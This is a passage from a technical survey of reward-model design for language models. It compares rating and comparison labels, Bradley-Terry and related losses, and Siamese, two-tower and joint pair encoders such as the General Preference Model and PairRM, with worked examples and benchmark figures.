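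Bansal and colleagues trained a third RoBERTa-Large model to separate the effect of the loss from that of the labels. They converted the ratings into pairs, dropped the ties and used the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives the percentage of wins against DaVinci-003.

| Labels and loss | Rating evaluation | Ranking evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error | 47.7 | 43.9 |
| Ratings converted to pairs, Bradley-Terry | 46.0 | 45.0 |
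| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | 42.0 | 47.3 |

Each model scores better when tested on the kind of feedback it was trained on. The loss isn't responsible, because the third model uses the same loss as the comparison-trained model but its results are much closer to those of the model trained with squared error. The two models trained on the same ratings with different losses differ by less than 2 points, even though converting the ratings to pairs discarded more than half of the comparisons.

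This is because ratings and comparisons often disagree. GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreed on only 42% of pairs, and people's on 41%. Most disagreements involved a tie under one method and a preference under the other. But even where both methods produced a clear winner, the winners differed in 38% of cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people. Two unrelated sets of labels with GPT-3.5-Turbo's mix of ties and preferences would agree on 38% of pairs, so 42% is only slightly better than chance.

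Some of this is noise. One model wrote all the responses, so many pairs were close in quality, and different people did the rating and the comparing. But people also seem to judge responses differently when they compare them than when they rate them one at a time. In one example, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about the word "peeling", with a long list of rules. Two of the three annotators who compared the responses preferred the second, one of them because the first was boring. The annotators who saw one response at a time checked it against the rules, and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. A reward model trained on ratings will learn to favour responses like the first, and a judge who rates responses separately will reward it for doing so.

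The evidence for the crossover is limited. With 553 instructions, each percentage has a sampling error of about 4 points either way, so neither evaluation is decisive alone. The labeller and the judge were also the same model, which favours each reward model under its own kind of feedback. In the main experiment, with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, human judges reproduced only half of the pattern. When they compared responses, the comparison-trained model improved on Alpaca-7B's ordinary responses by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When they rated responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively, which is practically a draw.

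In another experiment in the paper, which provides a baseline for the RoBERTa results, Alpaca-7B's ordinary responses won 41.9% of the time under rating evaluation and 36.9% under ranking evaluation, with the same judge and instructions. Over this baseline, picking the best of 64 responses with the comparison-trained RoBERTa gained about 10 points under ranking evaluation and nothing under rating evaluation, while the rating-trained model gained 6 to 7 points under both. A developer who used only one type of evaluation could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either model, so it is safer to use both, and to collect training labels in the form that best matches how users will judge the responses.

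### HelpSteer2-Preference

Bansal and colleagues had separate groups of people do the rating and the comparing, while Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA asked the same annotators to do both. Each annotator saw a prompt and two responses, rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could declare both responses invalid.

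Three to five people judged most pairs. For the comparisons, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three were still far apart and the ties, where the average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, much closer agreement than Bansal and colleagues found. This is probably because each person rated both responses just before comparing them, and the filtering removed much of the disagreement. The close agreement makes the comparison of the losses fair, but it may understate how much ratings and comparisons differ when people make them independently.

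All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a decoder with 70 billion parameters, and added a linear layer. Besides the plain Bradley-Terry loss and the version with a margin, Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled version:

L = −m log σ(Δ)

Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. If A is much better than B (m = 3) and Δ is 0.8, the plain loss is 0.371, the loss with a margin of 3 is 2.305 and the scaled loss is 1.113. Scaling has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference three times. Unlike the margin, it doesn't require a gap of any particular size, so the loss stays fairly low when the model ranks the pair correctly.

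| Training | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best model trained with Bradley-Terry alone are 0.3 points apart. Sampling error on such an average is about one point, so this is a tie. Plain Bradley-Terry training trails regression by 1.5 points, and the scaled loss closes most of that gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the losses matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of each preference. But the margin also uses preference strength, and it didn't help.

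The best results came from using both losses in turn. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on the comparisons with the scaled loss, which gave 93.7. Finally, they applied ExPO, which extends the change in weights from the first model to the second further in the same direction. They chose an extrapolation factor of 1.52 after a search. The resulting model scored 94.1 and ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. The runner-up scored 93.8, so the lead was within sampling error.

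The order of the two stages matters. When Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons first and ratings second, the score was 92.2, lower than for regression alone. They attribute this to the scale of the scores. A Bradley-Terry model can produce scores from about −35 to 5, so its first errors are very large when it starts training on ratings between 0 and 4. Training on ratings first avoids this because the Bradley-Terry loss works with scores at any level. However, the finished model's scores no longer have a meaningful zero, so they are unsuitable for filtering with a fixed cut-off.

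A further test suggests that the second stage works because of the new labels. When Wang and colleagues ran it on pairs derived from the original ratings, the resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. Similarly, changing the loss on the same ratings made little difference for the third RoBERTa model. Cleaning the labels also mattered at least as much as the loss. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also averaging over all annotators, instead of the three who agreed most, lowered it further to 92.3.

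These scores are slightly inflated. For each setting, Wang and colleagues reported whichever of about four saved versions of the model did best on RewardBench. They also later found that 42 of their prompts shared a run of words with RewardBench prompts. Without those prompts, the two-stage model scored 93.3.

### From 70 billion parameters to an encoder

The two losses tied on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but they may not on an encoder less than a hundredth of its size. The Llama model scores 84.0 on RewardBench when asked to judge responses, without any reward-model training. Fewer than 7,000 pairs are enough to refine this ability, but an encoder has to learn most of it from the labels. With so little data, the extra information in ratings could help more, or differences between raters could do more harm.

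In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models, all decoders, on HelpSteer2's ratings and again on its comparisons. The smallest has 494 million parameters, not much more than DeBERTa-v3-large. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. The gap between the best versions of the two losses at 70 billion parameters was 0.3 points, so a developer with limited time should probably compare several encoders before comparing losses.

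Their results also show how much a reward model depends on its starting model's earlier training. A reward model built on the plain Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while one built on a version also trained on example responses to follow instructions scored 84.2, with most of the gain in Chat-Hard and Safety. Like the plain Llama model, BERT, DeBERTa and the other encoders covered here have had no such training, so the two-stage recipe would have a much weaker starting model. A first stage on a large set of cheap AI ratings might make up for some of that, but none of these studies tested it on an encoder.

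The training settings won't transfer directly either. Wang and colleagues used learning rates of 0.000001 to 0.000003, about a tenth of those that worked for DeBERTa-v3-base. They trained for two passes on the ratings but one on the comparisons, because a second led to overfitting. An encoder may need a different number of passes, and the loss on held-out pairs is the best guide.

### Predicting a distribution of quality

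Both losses reduce a response to a single number. If half the raters give a poem 0 and the other half give it 4, squared error is lowest at a score of 2, the same as for a poem that everyone finds mediocre. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a model that predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It can learn these probabilities from comparisons alone. The probability that the chosen response wins is the probability that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected response's distribution:

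P(chosen wins) = Σ_s p_c(s) · P_r(rating below s)

The loss is minus the log of this probability. Suppose there are only three ratings, and the model gives response A probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and response B probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A wins if it draws a 2 and B draws a 1, or if it draws a 3 and B draws a 1 or 2, so its probability of winning is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.51. B wins with probability 0.16, and they tie with probability 0.33. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties.

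The paper proves that the continuous version of this idea reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when the difference between the two responses' qualities follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, centred on r_c − r_r. This is the earlier assumption about annotators' biases, except that the randomness is now in the response's quality. In these terms, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that all responses have quality distributions of the same shape and width, which differ only in position. The more general model can give an uncontroversial answer a narrow distribution and a divisive poem one with two peaks. The version with nine ratings only approximates the continuous one, so the Bradley-Terry model isn't an exact special case of it.

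Comparisons alone still don't give the ratings an absolute meaning. Moving both distributions up by one rating leaves the probability of winning unchanged, as long as neither runs off the end of the scale, so the scale limits the free constant but doesn't remove it. The paper also shows that the loss never discourages moving the chosen response's probability towards 9 or the rejected response's towards 1. To anchor the scale, the researchers label some responses good, normal or bad and train the model to concentrate their probability on ratings 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. This again requires absolute judgements, but with only three levels, and unlabelled pairs remain usable.

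The researchers trained Qwen2.5 decoders with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 samples. Replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry in the 32-billion-parameter model lowered performance by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. In a test on role-playing conversations with the 7-billion-parameter model, overall scores were 66.3 for plain Bradley-Terry, 67.9 for Bradley-Terry with a margin, 68.1 for the new loss and 70.2 with the quality labels added. The margin closed most of the gap between Bradley-Terry and the new loss, and adding the quality labels improved the score more than switching from Bradley-Terry with a margin to the new loss.

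The quality labels also reduced the expected calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. To measure this, the researchers grouped the nine ratings into bad, normal and good and compared the model's confidence with checked labels. The error concerns confidence in a response's absolute quality, so it isn't comparable with the pairwise calibration errors discussed earlier. The paper doesn't report this error for a Bradley-Terry model.

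For best-of-N, the model still has to produce one number per response. The paper uses the probability-weighted average rating, which is 2.5 for A and 2.0 for B in the three-rating example. Using the most probable rating instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

An encoder could use the same loss with nine outputs instead of one. For a large encoder, the head would then have 9,225 parameters instead of 1,025, a negligible increase. The Qwen models, however, use the language model's existing next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 instead of a new head, so they draw on what it learned about numbers in pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa could in principle do something similar by filling in a masked rating, since they learned to predict hidden words. DeBERTa-v3 is less suited to this because its main network learned to detect replaced tokens. With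 a new head, any of these encoders would have to learn the difference between a 6 and a 7 from the preference data alone.

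## Siamese encoders, which read each response separately

A scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss is already Siamese, since it runs the same encoder on each response separately and compares the responses only by subtracting their scores in the loss. Developers often put both responses in one batch for speed, but attention doesn't cross between texts in a batch.

### Two-tower encoding and Sentence-BERT

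A Siamese reward model still encodes each response together with its prompt. Two-tower encoding also separates the prompt from the response, turning each into its own vector, and a simple function of the two vectors gives the score.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) brought this design to BERT for matching sentences. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, ordinary BERT must read all 49,995,000 pairs, which takes about 65 hours on one GPU. Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence once, taking about 5 seconds for all 10,000, and then compares the stored vectors in about 0.01 seconds. A two-tower reward model could likewise store a vector for each prompt and each response. A Siamese scalar model can also store a response's vector, but that vector is valid only for the prompt the encoder read with it.

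A drawback of two-tower models is that prompt and response tokens can't attend to each other. Suppose a user asks for exactly three reasons against a proposal. If the encoder reads the prompt and response together, attention can connect "three" and "against" to the list in the response. A two-tower model encodes the response without the prompt, so the response's vector has to record the number of reasons, the stance and anything else a user might ask for.

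Reimers and Gurevych measured a similar loss on 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which people had rated for similarity. The table gives the rank correlation with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Same topics in training and test | Test topic left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, both arguments in one input | 74.84 | 57.23 |
| Sentence-BERT-base | 74.13 | 50.65 |
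| BERT-large, both arguments in one input | 76.38 | 60.34 |
| Sentence-BERT-large | 75.93 | 53.10 |

Separate encoding lowered scores by less than a point on familiar topics but by about 7 points on a new one. BERT can compare two unfamiliar arguments word by word, whereas Sentence-BERT has to produce a sensible vector for each one separately, and two training topics are evidently too few to learn that. The second column is more relevant to reward models because they are constantly used on unfamiliar prompts. The 7-point drop isn't an estimate for a two-tower reward model, though, since preference data covers far more than two topics and predicting similarity is a different task.

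The vectors also depend heavily on fine-tuning. Reimers and Gurevych compared sentence vectors by cosine similarity on seven similarity test sets. Averaged token vectors from BERT without fine-tuning gave a mean correlation of 54.81, and CLS vectors gave 29.19. Averaged GloVe vectors, an older method with one fixed vector per word, reached 61.32, and Sentence-BERT-base reached 74.89. But a logistic regression on BERT vectors without fine-tuning averaged 84.94% on seven classification tasks, close to Sentence-BERT's 87.41%. Much of the information was therefore already in the BERT vectors, but cosine similarity gives every entry equal weight, while a regression can ignore the uninformative ones.

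### Reading a preference from two vectors

The same issue arises when a developer has to turn two response vectors into a preference. The table compares six ways to do this, including a skew-symmetric product, explained below. Let u and v be the vectors for responses A and B, and let u∗v be their entry-by-entry product. A cycle means that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Readout | Scores a single response? | Does swapping the inputs flip the answer? | Can it represent cycles? |
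|---|---|---|---|
| Two scalar scores, subtracted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosine between u and v | No | No, the value stays the same | No, it expresses no preference |
| Cosine of each response with the prompt, subtracted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linear classifier on u, v, u − v and u∗v | No | Only after averaging over both orders | No, once averaged |
| The same classifier with a hidden layer | No | Only after averaging over both orders | Yes |
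| Skew-symmetric product | No | Yes | Yes |

The cosine between two responses' vectors measures how alike they are. It is the same in either order, so it can't show which response is better. For example, if response A is encoded as u = (0.8, 0.6) and response B as v = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.96 both ways. A two-tower model can use cosine to rank the responses by comparing each one with the prompt. If the prompt's vector is (1, 0), the cosines are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so A scores 0.2 higher.

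That readout has two problems. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the score difference can't exceed 2 and the predicted probability can't exceed 0.881, unless the developer multiplies the cosine by a learned factor. Also, if the same encoder processes prompts and responses in the same way, a response that repeats the prompt word for word gets an identical vector and therefore the highest possible cosine, 1. Training can't change this, so the developer has to treat the two kinds of text differently, for example by putting a marker in front of each prompt.

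A classifier on both vectors is more flexible. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, using a classifier on u, v and the absolute difference |u − v|. The resulting vectors scored 80.78 on a similarity test. Removing |u − v| lowered the score to 66.04, and adding u∗v to the original three features gave 80.44. These results are a poor guide for preferences because |u − v| and u∗v are the same whichever response comes first, so a classifier given only those two features can't identify the preferred one. A preference classifier needs u and v themselves or the signed difference u − v.

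### Averaging over both orders

Let g(A, B) be the classifier's output when A comes first, with positive values favouring A. Nothing forces g(B, A) to be its exact opposite. If g(A, B) = 1.5 and g(B, A) = 0.9, the classifier favours whichever response comes first. The remedy is to combine the two outputs:

h(A, B) = ½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)]

Swapping the responses gives ½[g(B, A) − g(A, B)], which is −h(A, B), so the predicted preference now always flips. In the example, h(A, B) is 0.3, which gives a 57% chance that A is preferred. The small classifier runs twice, but the encoder still runs only once per response.

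The same formula shows how little a linear classifier adds to a scalar head. Write its output as

g(A, B) = a·u + b·v + c·(u − v) + d·(u∗v) + k

where a, b, c and d are lists of weights and k is a constant. Averaging over both orders leaves

h(A, B) = (½(a − b) + c)·(u − v)

The product and the constant cancel, leaving one weighted sum for A minus the same weighted sum for B, which is a difference between two scalar scores. A Siamese classifier without a hidden layer is therefore a scalar reward model with a possible position bias, and it can't represent a real cycle. It can produce false cycles if the developer doesn't average the two orders. For example, a classifier that always picks the first response will choose A over B, B over C and C over A when the pairs come in those orders.

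Position bias can be very large. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) re-examined a small network that compares two replies using a frozen language model's internal vectors. The network had appeared to pick the human-preferred reply in about 95% of HH-RLHF test pairs, but that reply had always come first. When rerun on the same pairs, the network scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaging over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

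The order of the replies still biased the result, even though Kirin had shuffled it during training and the network received only the difference between the two replies' vectors. A network with hidden layers and constants need not give opposite outputs for u − v and v − u. The bias disappeared by the fourth pass through the training data, but averaging over both orders removes it exactly at any stage.

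Developers who include each pair in both orders also have to keep the two copies together, in either the training set or the test set. An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 84.5% for a linear readout whose test set contained reversed copies of its training examples. The corrected figure is 61.5%.

### The General Preference Model and rock-paper-scissors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found a readout that flips automatically and can represent cycles without a classifier. Their General Preference Model replaces the scalar head with one that gives each response a short vector with an even number of entries. With two entries, response A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and response B has (b₁, b₂), and the preference score is

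s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The sigmoid of s(A, B) is the probability that A wins. Swapping the responses reverses the score's sign, which is what "skew-symmetric" means, and a response compared with itself scores 0. With more entries, the model calculates this product for each successive pair of entries and adds the results. A second small head uses the prompt to set each product's weight, so correctness could count for more on an arithmetic question than on a poem. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics back to generalisations of classical utility theory.

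For rock-paper-scissors, place the three options on a circle, 120 degrees apart:

- rock = (1, 0)
- scissors = (−0.5, 0.866)
- paper = (−0.5, −0.866)

The three scores are then

- rock against scissors: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- scissors against paper: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- paper against rock: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each option beats the next with probability 0.704. Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1 before applying the sigmoid, which would raise the probability to 0.9998. No set of scalar scores can reproduce this cycle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the limitation in terms of free parameters. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, and a Bradley-Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them.

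If the second entry is always 1, the product reduces to a₁ − b₁, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. When both entries can vary, two are enough to produce a cycle, as the example above shows. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a follow-up that splits preferences into a transitive and a cyclic part, instead describes cycles as needing more than two entries.

A response's vector alone doesn't measure how good the response is. For best-of-N, a developer can average each candidate's score against all the candidates. Because the product is linear in each vector, this average equals the candidate's score against the average vector, so N runs of the encoder are still enough. But the winner depends on which other candidates are in the pool. With one rock, one paper and one pair of scissors, the average vector is zero and all three tie. If a second rock is added, paper wins with an average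 score of 0.217.

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 Skywork pairs. On RewardBench, gemma-2b-it averaged 74.85 with the Bradley-Terry loss and 82.29 with six-entry vectors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved much less, from 90.56 to 91.90 with eight-entry vectors.

The ability to represent cycles can't explain these gains, because RewardBench's items are separate pairs and a scalar model could in principle get every one right. The extra outputs or the weights computed from the prompt may have helped, but the baseline also looks weak. In the NormBT experiments, plain Bradley-Terry training of the same 2-billion-parameter model on a Skywork dataset of about the same size averaged 78.63. Using that score as the baseline would halve the gap, though the training settings differed, so the comparison is rough.

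To test cycles directly, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback's separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of responses where A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third. Their model ranked 100% of these pairs correctly, while the Bradley-Terry models got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. A scalar model can always get two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right but never all three, so its ceiling is 66.7%. Most of the Bradley-Terry results are close to that ceiling, although Zhang and colleagues compare them with random guessing.

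The perfect score shows that the model can store cycles, but not that it can predict them on new prompts. The datasets had only 216 to 363 examples, the researchers trained for 50 passes, and the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs. The cycles also came from switching between qualities, so no annotator had expressed them.

There is some evidence that AI judges produce cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that picked at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so some of these cycles may be noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a language model switches between several internally consistent orderings.

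If that is right, a developer could keep scalar scores by training several heads on one encoder, each giving every response its own score, and averaging their predicted probabilities. In the earlier example of three annotators whose consistent rankings add up to a cycle, three heads that each learned a different annotator's ranking with wide score gaps would average 67% for A over B, B over C and C over A.

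Zhang and colleagues also used their reward models to train language models, with mixed results. After three rounds of their own training method with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 41.5% with the General Preference Model and 38.6% with Bradley-Terry. But the responses were 65% longer, and the length-corrected win rate was 39.0% with the General Preference Model and 40.4% with Bradley-Terry.

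### Interaction distillation

The General Preference Model changes how a developer compares two vectors, but the encoder still produces each one without access to the other response. Zang (2025) argues in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* that this separation is itself a defect. Zang also objects that most reward models are decoders, in which attention runs in one direction and the last part of the text gets too much weight.

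As evidence for the second complaint, Zang masked HH-RLHF texts from the front and found that accuracy hardly changed until about 80% of the text was masked. But the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply. Masking the front mostly removes conversation they share, so accuracy could stay about the same even in a model with well-distributed attention.

Zang's remedy is to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model to imitate the attention of a much smaller encoder that reads both responses together:

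1. Zang fine-tunes DeBERTa-large on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. This is the teacher.
2. For each preference pair, the teacher reads both prompt-response texts as one input. Its last layer gives an attention map, which records how much each token attends to every other token, both within a response and across the two.
3. The Llama model reads each response separately. The training program then takes its internal query and key vectors, which determine attention, and calculates what the map would look like if every token could attend to every other, including those in the other response.
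4. The program adds the distance between the two maps to the Bradley-Terry loss.

The calculated maps exist only during training, where they add about 5% to the time per batch. Afterwards the Llama model reads one response at a time, with its usual one-way attention. It is still a Siamese scalar model, so it can't compare two answers token by token or represent a cycle. (Anyone who rebuilds this will have to solve one problem that the loss formula passes over. It subtracts the maps entry by entry, but DeBERTa and Llama 3 split text into different tokens.)

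Zang trained two language models with PPO, one using the distilled reward model and the other using a plain Bradley-Terry reward model. GPT-4o compared their responses in five rounds of 100 samples. The counts below are averages per round.

| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 37 | 39 | 24 | 60.66% | 56.5% |
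| Harmlessness | 42 | 36 | 22 | 65.63% | 60.0% |
| Summarisation | 49 | 21 | 30 | 62.03% | 59.5% |

Zang excludes ties from the win rates, which makes the advantage look larger, but the distilled model is still ahead when ties are counted. It also did better on pairs unlike its training data. Across RewardBench's four categories and two from a second benchmark, RMB, average accuracy rose from 64.83% to 68.08%, with the largest gain in Reasoning.

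Zang's ablations suggest that reading across responses accounts for little of this. Removing the part of the loss for attention between the responses lowered the win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness by 2.44 points on average, while removing the part for attention within each text lowered them by 8.30 points. Zang concludes that attention to the prompt matters more than attention between the two responses, which is also an argument against two-tower encoding.

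A reward model built on BERT or DeBERTa may not need the larger part of the remedy, because its encoder already attends in both directions within each text. Part of the benefit may also come from what the teacher learned about entailment. Two-way attention alone wasn't enough, since using a DeBERTa teacher without the SNLI training lowered the win rates by 5.41 points.

### Comparing replies after separate encoding

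Kirin's paper more directly compares scoring replies separately with reading them together. It uses Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin froze the model, averaged its token vectors for each HH-RLHF conversation, and trained two small networks on 32,000 pairs. The first scores each reply and subtracts one score from the other. The second takes both vectors, their difference and their product, and uses the formula for averaging over both orders.

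On 8,000 held-out pairs, separate scoring reached 64.9% and joint reading 65.6%. The 95% interval for joint reading's lead is 0.0 to 1.4 points. Kirin had decided in advance to count the lead as an advantage only if the whole interval lay above zero, so he calls the result unresolved. In two secondary comparisons, the differences were −0.3 and 0.0 points, and both intervals ruled out a lead of more than one point. The test covers only one family of language models, one dataset and small networks whose best settings lay at the edge of the range Kirin searched.

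Testing a linear readout couldn't have answered the question, because a linear score of u − v is a difference between two separate scores. Kirin's two linear readouts do allow a comparison of losses, however. One is a Bradley-Terry model on frozen vectors, and the other is the win-or-lose classifier that did well on noisy simulated labels. On real human labels they scored 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference within sampling error, so the classifier's advantage in the simulations didn't appear here.

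Zang's gains and Kirin's near-tie are compatible because Zang and Kirin bring the responses together at different stages of processing. In Kirin's experiment, the language model had already read each response separately and compressed it into an average vector. If that vector doesn't record a wrong digit, no later comparison can recover it. Zang addresses the earlier stage, where tokens of one response could attend to those of the other.

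Zang's distilled model also reads each response separately, so its gains show that better training can improve this kind of encoder. This is consistent with Kirin's finding that comparing the finished vectors adds little. Neither experiment trains the same encoder twice on the same pairs, once with the responses as separate inputs and once with both in one input.

Reimers and Gurevych ran that kind of comparison for sentence similarity. With 5,749 training pairs, BERT-base reading both sentences together and Sentence-BERT-base scored about the same, at 84.30 and 84.67. Joint reading scored higher only when both models were first trained on about a million entailment pairs, with 88.33 against 85.35. If preferences behave similarly, joint reading may not help a developer with a few thousand pairs, even if it would help one with a much larger dataset.

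## PairRM and TinyRM, which read both responses together

PairRM and TinyRM are encoder reward models that put the prompt and both responses into one input. PairRM uses DeBERTa-v3-large with a small new network on top. TinyRM uses ModernBERT and has it fill in a blank with the number of the better response.

### What joint reading adds and gives up

Suppose a user asks when the Peace of Westphalia was signed, and two otherwise identical answers give 1648 and 1684. A Siamese model encodes each answer separately, so it has to preserve the date in a vector that also represents the rest of the answer. In a joint pair encoder, the tokens of one date can attend to those of the other from the first layer on, and later layers can focus on the difference. This only helps the model find where the responses differ, and it must still have learned which date is right.

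A joint pair encoder gives up some properties that a scalar model has automatically. It gives no score for a single response, so it can't filter a pool with a fixed cut-off, and it can't supply the reward that PPO needs without a workaround. Its rankings can also be inconsistent. For three responses, it produces six outputs, one for each ordered pair, and nothing in the architecture prevents it from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, or from reversing its ranking of A and B when they swap places in the input.

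### PairRM's input and output

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, describe a system that sends an instruction to 11 open language models, ranks their responses, and has another model merge the best three. They call the ranking part PairRanker. PairRM is a later version trained on preference datasets, which Jiang and colleagues released in November 2023. The paper gives the design:

1. The program joins the prompt, response A and response B into one text, with a special marker token in front of each part and separators between them.
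2. DeBERTa-v3-large reads the whole text. The program keeps only the final vectors at the three markers, x for the prompt, a for response A and b for response B.
3. It joins x and a into one list of numbers, and x and b into another. The same five-layer network turns each list into a score, s_A or s_B.
4. It subtracts the scores, s(A, B) = s_A − s_B. A positive result favours A.

The last step works like a scalar reward model, except that the vector a already contains information about response B. The score s_A is valid only for the comparison with B, so A gets a different score when the other response is C. Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving out the prompt's vector and averaging the token vectors. They report that the version above worked best, but give no figures.

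LLM-Blender's page for the Hugging Face version of PairRM gives two example outputs. For the prompt "hello!", PairRM outputs 1.90 when response A is "hi!" and response B is an insult. For "I love you!", it outputs −1.25 when response A is "I hate you!" and response B is "I love you, too!"

The prompt and both responses share one input limit. PairRM allows 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each response, or 2,048 in total, according to LLM-Blender's model card. The code lets the responses use whatever a short prompt leaves over, so with a 100-token prompt each response can have 974 tokens. The paper's version allowed only 128 tokens each for the prompt and the two responses, which would cut off many chatbot answers after a paragraph.

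### Training labels and loss

Jiang and colleagues trained the paper's version of PairRM on automatic labels, without human comparisons. They collected 110,000 instructions with reference answers, used 100,000 of them for training, and generated responses with the 11 language models. In each training pair, they labelled as better the response with the higher BARTScore, a measure of similarity to the reference answer. They used about five pairs per instruction and sometimes included the reference itself as a candidate. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote about 93% of the reference answers, so the labels mostly favour responses similar to those of OpenAI's models.

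For one pair, the paper prints the loss as

L = −z_A log σ(s_A) − z_B log σ(s_B)

where z is 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse. The worse response drops out of this formula, so a network could bring the loss close to zero by giving every response a high score. The paper calls the loss binary cross-entropy, and the full form of that loss also penalises a high score for the worse response. Jiang and colleagues presumably used the full form, which is the loss of the win-or-lose classifier described earlier, except that each score now depends on both responses. They also tried squared error and ranking losses, and found cross-entropy "simply good enough".

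With this loss, s_A estimates the log-odds that A beats B, and s_B estimates the log-odds that B beats A, which is about −s_A. PairRM's output is the difference between them, so it is about twice the log-odds that A beats B. If the released PairRM kept the paper's loss, an output of 1.90 means a probability of σ(0.95) = 0.72, not σ(1.90) = 0.87. A developer who needs probabilities should fit a temperature on held-out pairs. This reasoning suggests a temperature near 2, before any correction for overconfidence.

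The developers trained the released PairRM on six public preference datasets instead of BARTScore labels. OpenAssistant had used four of them, and the other two are Chatbot Arena conversations and UltraFeedback. The model card describes all six as human-preference datasets, but an AI model judged UltraFeedback, and one of the four OpenAssistant datasets consists of synthetic pairs, which every OpenAssistant model ranked almost perfectly.

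### Order effects

DeBERTa uses each token's position, so swapping the two responses changes the input and can change the result. To counter this, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses during training. The trained model gave the same result in both orders more than 90% of the time. It was more consistent and more accurate when the two responses differed more in quality.

If swapping the responses flips 10% of the verdicts, the model is wrong about those pairs in one of the two orders, so its accuracy over random orders can't exceed 95%. That is tolerable for most uses. It matters more if a program always puts the same kind of response first, such as the current model's before an older model's, because any remaining position bias then favours one side. The formula from the previous section corrects this by taking half the difference between the scores from the two orders,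 but a joint pair encoder has to run in full for each order. The example code on LLM-Blender's page runs only one order, so a developer who copies it has to add the second.

### From pairs to a ranking

To rank more than two responses, a developer has to combine the pairwise results. Jiang and colleagues compare three ways of doing this. Suppose the model gives these outputs for responses A, B and C, where a positive number favours the response listed first:

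| Listed first | Listed second | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.5 |
| B | A | −0.1 |
| A | C | 0.3 |
| C | A | −0.1 |
| B | C | 2.4 |
| C | B | −1.6 |

MaxLogits adds a response's outputs from the comparisons where it came first and subtracts those where it came second. A gets 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0, B gets 3.4 and C gets −4.4, so B ranks first. Each pair contributes s(A, B) − s(B, A), which removes position bias just as averaging over both orders does.

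MaxWins only counts victories. A has four, B has two and C has none, so A wins.

The bubble run starts with one response, compares it with the next, keeps the winner and continues to the end of the list. Here it also returns A.

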